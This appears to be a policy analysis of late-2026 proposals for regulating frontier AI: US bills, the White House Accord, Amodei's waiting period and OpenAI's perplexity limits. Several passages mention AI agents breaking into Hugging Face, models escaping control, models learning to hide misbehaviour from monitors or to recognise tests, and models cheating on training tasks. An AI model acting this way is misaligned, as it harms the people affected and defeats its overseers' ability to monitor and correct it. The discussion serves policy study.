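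Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes rules for developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and have either AI revenue above $500 million a year or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. Unlike California's law, these rules would place heavy duties on a start-up with no sales if it spent enough on research. Developers would have to test their models, publish summaries of the results, and let independent evaluators assess them.

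Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. The first accusation deserves attention because a large company can afford evaluators more easily than a small one, but the proposal's revenue and spending limits exempt small companies. When Anthropic dropped its pause pledge, it argued that a pause by one company does not stop the others. The proposal fits that argument, since a law covering every large developer would deal with the problem.

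### Three proposals

Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House in July. In September, Senate negotiators including Majority Leader John Thune, Republican Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were discussing a separate draft. In October, Politico revealed that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers its own draft bill.

The table draws on the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and on press accounts of the other two. The casualty and damage figures follow California's SB 53.

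| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act | Senate draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control | A "present or impending" risk of harm on the same scale, from a longer list of causes | A model that the government considers unsafe |
| Who decides | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request | The Secretary of Commerce, with a hearing and court review afterwards | The government, though the company can go to federal court |
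| Standard of proof | Not reported | A preliminary determination for a first order and a written finding for a final one; "adequate evidence" at a hearing | Not settled |
| Internal use | Covers use, but press accounts leave unclear whether a judge could stop training | Covers development, deployment and internal use | Press accounts mention only release |
| State law | Overrides rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports | Bars new duties on the same three subjects | Blocks enforcement of state laws on some AI risks |

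The list of causes in Anthropic's draft leaves out chemical weapons. A model that could guide a novice through making a nerve agent might therefore be impossible to stop under the draft, even if the danger were immediate. The FRONTIER Act covers chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber weapons, along with crimes such as murder and theft that a model commits without meaningful human oversight.

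The House bill also defines an imminent catastrophic risk broadly, as one that is present or impending. A risk can be present today even if the catastrophe is a year away, so the Secretary could argue that a model with stolen weights already qualifies. A court might read the definition more narrowly. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that supports the bill, wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. Early fixes matter most for a model with downloadable weights, because nobody can recall it after release.

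The Senate draft would give companies a duty of care to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, according to CNA's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary could ask a developer to prove it was taking reasonable steps and could send government auditors to test its products. The draft is closer to a safety case than the other two proposals, because the developer has to make the argument. But Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable", and judges would have faced the same difficulty under SB 1047.

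### How a stop would work under the House bill

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary can first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The developer must get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the danger is too urgent to wait. The provisional order lasts at most 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding on the current facts. A developer could be under restrictions for 135 days before the first renewal.

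Each order must describe the restrictions, the conditions for lifting them and, where possible, how the developer could fix the problem. It can cover particular users or depend on particular safeguards. For example, the Secretary could block only the users whom a jailbreak makes dangerous and lift the order once the developer fixes the jailbreak. The order also covers models the developer makes by modifying the suspended one, so the developer cannot get around it with a little more training.

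Breaking an order carries a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day, so it might still profit by breaking the order and paying the penalty. The criminal penalty for deliberate violations, up to ten years in prison, is a stronger deterrent because executives would have to serve the sentence themselves.

This process would be much clearer than the one Anthropic faced in June, but it has weaknesses. The developer would have 10 days to ask for a hearing, which an official chosen by the Secretary could run, and the Secretary would have 30 days to decide the result. Courts normally could not review a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one, except on constitutional grounds. A provisional order that lasted 18 days, as the June controls did, could therefore end before the Secretary ruled, and a judge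 might never consider whether the evidence had justified it. The Secretary would have to send Congress a copy of the order within three days, but would have to publish only final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order.

The bill also gives the Secretary a reason not to publish methods for judging the danger. Before making the finding for a final order, the department must apply any such methods it has published and attach a technical assessment, but it can skip this step if it has published none. Congress could remove the incentive by requiring the department to publish its methods in advance, leaving out details that would help attackers.

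Under Anthropic's draft bill, by contrast, someone outside the Commerce Department would see the evidence before a model went offline. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that Commerce officials could not act alone even if they concluded that the danger was imminent. Judges can issue emergency orders within hours, so this review need not be slow. But they would have to assess technical evidence in that time, and a cautious judge might refuse to stop a dangerous model because the experts disagreed.

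Both bills try to prevent officials from using other powers instead. Anthropic's draft bars any other agency from suspending a model. The House bill bars the whole federal government, including the president, from restricting a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk except through the bill's process. But this might not have prevented the June order. The department could have said it wanted to keep American technology from China and was making no claim about an imminent catastrophe. Anthropic would then have had to persuade a court that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason for the order.

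### What outside verifiers would judge

The House bill uses outside verifiers to help the Secretary notice dangers. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years must hire a licensed verification organisation. The verifier can see unredacted records at any time and has 72 hours to report a model that it considers an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic's draft sets the same deadline for evaluators who register with the department, and lets companies pay them as long as the payment does not depend on the result.

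The verifiers in the House bill would judge adequacy as well as compliance, which goes further than the audits in Illinois. They would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model is likely to bring $50 billion in benefits and has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the model would pass, although a red line against taking a 1 percent chance of such a disaster would forbid it. The standard also favours developers that make optimistic forecasts of the benefits, unless the verifier challenges them.

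The bill applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and officials may raise that number but not lower it. That would become a problem if better methods let developers train dangerous models with fewer operations. Anthropic anticipates this in its framework and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make more sense.

### The fight over state laws

All three proposals would pre-empt, or override, some state laws. Companies want one set of rules, while opponents fear that Congress will replace strong state laws with a weak federal one. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, 2026).

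Obernolte and Trahan's earlier discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. More than 200 state legislators (104 Democrats and 98 Republicans) asked Congress to remove this provision, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought the draft contained the best federal safety framework anyone had proposed but was harmful overall because it overrode so many state laws (*Congress Should Do Something*, 2026).

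The FRONTIER Act is narrower. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says it targets laws like those of California, New York and Illinois. States would keep their powers over how people use AI, harm to children and their own purchases. The bill's wording is less clear than the summary. It bars states from enforcing "new substantive obligations", and California could argue that an obligation dating from January 2026 is not new.

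In some respects, the House bill would improve on what it replaces. Developers would have to report the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control even if nobody was hurt, so the attack on Hugging Face would be easier to classify than under California's law. Federal officials would also set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. But developers could still change their frameworks and wait up to 30 days to publish a justification. New York's new office could probably no longer respond with extra reporting rules if the federal requirements proved too weak.

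Anthropic argued in June that states should keep all their power to pass AI laws unless Congress enacted a strong federal one. Its October draft is consistent with that position only if the draft is itself a strong federal law. Bullock called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it went further than what other leading developers had offered, but was weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Gold (2026) reports in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* that the reaction put Anthropic on the defensive. By 30 November, Amodei wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

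### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported, but it has no legal force.

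The accord could take effect without an act of Congress, and outside auditors might find problems that a company had missed. However, the accord gives nobody the power to stop a model. Several companies that signed the Seoul commitments failed to publish the safety frameworks they had promised, so a signature is weak evidence that a company will keep its promises. Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that the public would be at risk if even one company abandoned its commitments.

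A coalition that includes Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) had made a similar argument to Senate leaders two weeks before the signing. It wrote that voluntary transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards, and it asked the government to set those standards, require independent audits and leave states free to go further.

### The bills in December 2026

The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote by the full House in December. Trahan was instead rewriting the bill and might continue without him, according to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her new version would override only state laws that are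 weaker than the federal one, and would add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement.

Anthropic's bill was still an early, private draft on 5 November, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Newsquawk (2026), citing Punchbowl, reported that the Senate negotiators had been close to a proposal but that disagreements with Anthropic had put it on hold. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, had meanwhile published her own framework.

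Cantwell's framework may now matter more, because Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January. Any bill that has not passed by then expires, and its sponsors must reintroduce it. Trump said in September that existing powers were adequate, which suggests he might veto a new bill. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, normally 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Democrats will have 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, so they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

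## Proposals for limits that all developers would share

The bills in Congress would apply only within US jurisdiction. In September 2025, a group of scientists, politicians and AI researchers called for an international agreement on things AI must never do or be used for. Anthropic and OpenAI each published their own proposal for common limits on 30 November 2026, a few hours apart.

### The call for red lines

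Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations on 22 September 2025. More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations signed it. The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and a few senior staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The companies themselves did not sign. The signatories asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and to make them enforceable.

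The call left the choice of red lines to governments. Its organisers suggested limits on how people use AI, such as a ban on putting it in command of nuclear weapons. They also suggested limits on how AI systems behave, such as a ban on systems that copy themselves without human approval.

A ban on a capability is stricter than a ban on a use or a behaviour, because it forbids a model that could do something dangerous even if the model never does it. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with the ability to build serious cyberattacks but blocked requests for them. A capability ban would forbid that release, even though a ban on using AI for cyberattacks would allow it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face would have violated a ban on unauthorised behaviour, but nobody could have enforced that ban until the agents had acted.

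A capability ban lets a regulator step in before any harm occurs, but it also denies the model to people who would use it to find and repair flaws in their own software. Governments may therefore find it easier to agree on bans on particular uses, even though these offer the least protection against a model that escapes control.

As of early December 2026, a few weeks before the deadline, governments do not appear to have reached the agreement. The United States has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could help both countries respond to an accident, but it would not limit what either may build.

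### Amodei's five principles

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because he thinks developers can build it safely. He wants developers to slow down enough to make it safe. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he proposes five principles for a federal law that would apply only to frontier companies.

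| Principle | What the law would do |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Make companies assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they start to train a new frontier model or to use it internally, and disclose serious incidents |
| Testing and auditing | Have agencies or licensed outsiders test models, and let the government block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public is unacceptable |
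| Embedded evaluators | Give outsiders roughly employee-like access to judge whether safety controls are adequate and work as described |
| Speed limit | Make companies wait before they use a much more capable model to improve its successors |
| Pacing | Let the government block models that pass set capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security |

The first two principles would apply to the internal models that European law may not cover. They also go further than the draft bill that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers, which would let a judge act only against an imminent catastrophe. Amodei asks for a "well-defined administrative process" so that officials cannot block a model arbitrarily or in secret, as Anthropic believed they had in June.

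The fifth principle resembles the pause pledge that Anthropic dropped in February, except that a government agency would enforce it on every frontier developer. The agency would also set the thresholds. Amodei suggests no values for them, so nobody can tell whether the rule would have stopped any existing model.

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) supports the first three principles but objects to the fifth. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, would rather cap the computing power companies may use for AI research. He thinks the science of risk assessment is so immature that officials and companies will inevitably dispute whether a model is safe enough. A cap avoids that dispute because an inspector only has to measure computer use. But it slows harmless research, and it would need regular tightening as researchers learned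 to do more with the same computers.

### How a waiting period slows development

Recursive self-improvement covers a wide range of activities. At one end, companies have used models for years to write code that filters training data. At the other, a model would build its successor, which would build the next one, with no human taking part in the process or understanding it. Amodei calls this extreme "full RSI" and thinks no company should attempt it. He says models cannot do it yet but may be able to soon.

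Amodei's proposed dividing line is a waiting period during which a company could not use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to make future frontier models more capable. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, since it keeps the loop of models improving later models from accelerating and gives people time to study each one.

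Suppose, with invented numbers, that building a successor takes 120 days with the old model's help, and that the new model would double the speed of the work. A company that switches to the new model immediately finishes in 60 days. If it has to wait 60 days before switching, it does half the work during the wait and the other half in the next 30 days, so it finishes in 90 days, 30 days later than it would have without the wait.

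A wait of *w* days delays the successor by *w* × (1 − 1/*s*) days, where *s* is how many times faster the new model makes the work. This holds as long as the wait ends before the old model would have finished the work.

| Speed-up from the new model | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 60-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1 day | 5 days | 8 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
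| 10 times | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

A waiting period slows research only slightly when a new model barely helps with it, and slows it most when the model would do most of the research. This makes a waiting period better targeted than a fixed delay to every training run.

Using his group's forecasting model, Lifland estimates that a legal waiting period beginning in January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and delay AI's ability to do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These figures are medians of very wide distributions. They also assume that the rule would cover every small improvement to a model, which Lifland admits is generous.

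Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself. Lifland estimates that this would delay the same two milestones by about two weeks and four weeks respectively if Anthropic kept following it while AI research accelerated. He estimates that the company's six-week delay in pretraining will push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because other research continues, but he thinks this figure is slightly too low.

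### What the waiting period would miss

The rule is based on time, which is easy to check, but somebody has to decide which models it covers. If each new model is 10 percent better than the last on some agreed measure, a regulator might not call any single step significant, even though five steps compound to a 61 percent improvement. The regulator could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that had completed a waiting period.

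When the wait begins also matters, because developers save copies of a model throughout training, and a copy from a few weeks before the end may already be much better than the previous model. If the wait begins only when training ends, a developer could use that copy for research first. A workable law would have to cover unfinished models.

Anthropic exempts alignment, security and other safety work from its 14-day wait. Some exemption is sensible, since people need to study the new model during the wait and the model may help them find problems. But safety work can also make models more capable. If a new model finds and repairs training tasks that reward cheating, the next model will probably cheat less and learn more from the tasks. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that the company itself decides whether such work is exempt.

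Diario TI reports that Amodei's legal version also exempts safety work. A narrower exemption could let companies do safety research with the new model immediately but require them to keep the results, apart from urgent security fixes, out of the successor's training until the wait is over.

An embedded evaluator with access to computer records could check which model did each research job. This would be a large task at a company where Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code, but software could do much of it. Establishing the purpose of each job is harder, because the evaluator would have to read samples of the work and talk to the staff who requested it.

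For now, outsiders mostly have to trust Anthropic about the 14-day wait. Amodei presents it as an experiment, not a permanent commitment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company may lengthen the wait over time. Anthropic could also shorten it, which it could not do if the wait were required by law.

### OpenAI's limits relative to people

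In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". In a passage quoted in Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026), they argue that even a perfectly aligned AI could be beyond human control if it vastly exceeded human understanding.

Altman and Brockman propose a stricter limit than Amodei, whose principles would let a developer keep building more capable models as long as safety kept up. They think capability should have a ceiling even for a system that tries to do what people want. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and they asked other leading developers to make the same commitment.

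People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* explains that the proposed limits could rise as confidence in safety techniques grows and as people become more capable, so they are not strict red lines. A developer that wants to continue could argue that confidence has grown enough, so the proposal depends heavily on who decides whether it has. Altman and Brockman say that society should determine how far superintelligence may exceed people, but they do not say through what institution.

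Their second principle is that developers should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. This is close to requiring a safety case at every threshold. According to Infobae, they accept that applying the criteria will take some judgement.

The main criterion at the first threshold would be monitorability, or how reliably people can tell what a model is doing. OpenAI has found that more capable models are harder to monitor, as happened with GPT-6 Astra. Starting with monitoring makes sense because evidence about other safeguards depends on it. If a developer cannot see misbehaviour, it does not know whether its training has prevented the misbehaviour or taught the model to hide it.

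OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested a more specific condition eight days earlier. Developers would agree not to pass a common limit until they reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that he expects current alignment checks to get worse as models become better at recognising tests.

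### Perplexity as the yardstick

A common limit needs a common measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to the token, or fragment of text, that actually comes next. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability:

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p₁* + ln *p₂* + … + ln *p_N*) / *N*)

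Suppose a text has two tokens, and the model gives the first a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/8.

Average negative log probability: (0.69 + 2.08) / 2 = 1.39

Perplexity: exp(1.39) = 4

On average, the model is as uncertain as if it had to guess among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better predictions. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which would be 1.39 in this example.

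The table gives OpenAI's results on text held out of training. The percentages are the geometric mean of the probability the model assigned to the correct token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token | What OpenAI observed or expects |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 37 percent | GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 40 percent | GPT-4 could benefit from reasoning step by step |
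| About 0.76 | 47 percent | A model began to solve open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50 percent | Pachocki expects further major abilities, but does not know which |

Small improvements in prediction have come with large changes in what models can do. Pachocki stresses that it was not obvious in advance which abilities would appear at which level, and that OpenAI may not be testing for the next ones. This unpredictability is the best argument for a limit based on perplexity. A hacking threshold works only if somebody has thought of hacking and built a test for it, while a perplexity limit could stop a developer before it created a danger that nobody had foreseen. But the unpredictability also makes it hard to know where to set the limit.

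Perplexity also has an advantage over computing power. If better methods reduced the computing power needed to train a model, the model could fall below a computing threshold, but its perplexity would be about the same.

Mint's *Explained* lists several weaknesses that Pachocki acknowledges. One is that chain-of-thought reasoning makes a model much more capable in use but does not lower its perplexity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers this one of the two main problems, because perplexity measures only pretraining and so misses at least half of what matters. He notes that OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, despite almost three years of progress between them. A limit just beyond GPT-4 might therefore have allowed the whole development of reasoning models.

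The other main problem is comparing results across laboratories, which use different training data, test texts and ways of dividing text into tokens. Suppose two models each give a passage a total negative log probability of 90, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 125. The first has a log-perplexity of 0.90 and the second 0.72, although they predicted the passage equally well. A shared rule against going below 0.80 would stop only the second model's developer.

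Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would solve that part of the problem. Differences in training data are harder to correct for. A model trained mostly on software would do well on a test made of code and worse on one made of novels. Since OpenAI took its test data from its internal codebase, its results may be weak evidence of how well the models predict other kinds of text.

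Text is partly unpredictable, so log-perplexity also has a minimum that no model can go below, and nobody knows what it is. A move from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the avoidable error if the minimum were 0.60, but only about 17 percent if it were 0.30. The remaining steps could therefore matter much more than their size suggests.

Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures, according to InfoCom. Mowshowitz reports a worry from the philosopher Toby Ord that the curve's shape may be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that the test set is small. An independent body could verify such figures by keeping a large, varied set of texts secret and running every developer's base model on it. It would also have to check that each developer had handed over its best model, since a developer close to the limit would benefit from submitting a weaker one.

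Perplexity has no obvious connection to human ability either. No one can tell from a log-perplexity of 0.70 how far a model exceeds people, so a limit "relative to people" would also need other tests. OpenAI accepts that developers should combine perplexity with other evaluations.

Mowshowitz still calls on Anthropic, Google and other developers to publish their scores, because the trend across one company's models would be informative even if scores could not be compared between companies. He also quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who calls perplexity a natural measure to track and base limits on. He criticises Anthropic for preferring capability tests without naming a specific alternative. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) notes that no other developer had agreed to the proposal when Pachocki published his post.

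Altman suggested that perplexity could help developers keep their promise in the White House Accord to establish safety standards. That would include Google, Meta and xAI, which also signed, but not the Chinese developers.

### Whether one country can slow down alone

Both companies want common rules so that careful developers do not fall behind. Altman and Brockman cite OpenAI's September pause, which it began without knowing whether its competitors applied comparable standards. Meanwhile, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. An American law could keep careful developers from falling behind other American companies, but it could not make Chinese companies wait.

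President Trump has argued for lighter rules by citing the risk that China will catch up. Amodei replies that the United States can be somewhat cautious because it is ahead, and that it can extend its lead. According to InfoCom, he wants to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, stop remote access from China to data centres, and take stronger measures against the distillation of American models.

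Amodei says that American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Lifland estimates that a 60- to 90-day waiting period would delay the later milestone by three and a half to five months. That would fit within the American lead, but could use up most of it if the lead is only six months. A longer wait, or several other delays added to it, might exceed the lead.

Lifland thinks that learning to align superintelligent AI with high confidence will take many years, longer than any plausible American lead. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, he would have American companies resume but go as slowly as they could without losing.

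The disagreement is largely about how hard alignment is. Amodei's plan might be enough if another year of careful work would make the risk very small, but if the work takes ten years, waiting a few months would change little unless China also slowed down. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts without argument that good choices can make the risks very small. Nobody has aligned a superintelligent system, so Amodei's confidence is a weak basis for ruling out a pause.

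Lifland's plan has its own serious difficulty, since it relies on two governments that have shown little interest in slowing down. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto recounts the reactions to Amodei's first essay in September. Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the essay's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

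That reaction also shows a tension in Amodei's plan. The export controls meant to buy time for American safety work give China a reason to doubt that the United States wants to cooperate. The controls could still help negotiations if they convinced Chinese leaders that their country would lose a race, but they could also push China to race harder.

### Who would benefit from the rules

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that rules for companies that can afford "armies of lawyers" let the leading developers write the law and keep competitors out. He also says that Amodei thinks a great deal about controlling AI but not at all about controlling the officials who could shut it down.

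The first objection is plausible. Anthropic and OpenAI have each proposed a measure that suits them, since Anthropic prefers capability tests and OpenAI has already organised its data around perplexity. Amodei's rules would not apply to a start-up until it reached the frontier. But the waiting period would probably hurt the leaders most, because they have the best models to use in their research. A company that is behind could catch up slightly during the wait.

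The second objection leaves out Amodei's request for a defined process, though he leaves most of the defining to legislators. The Fable 5 order showed that officials can already interrupt a model without one, so the worry about unaccountable officials is a reason to write the law carefully.

Two other parts of Amodei's proposal make it look less like an attempt to protect Anthropic. States could still pass stricter rules in most areas, and companies would remain liable for harm caused by their negligence even if they had obeyed the new law. A company that mainly wanted protection from competitors and lawsuits would have asked for a single national standard and immunity for meeting it. Mowshowitz strongly agrees with both of Amodei's provisions.
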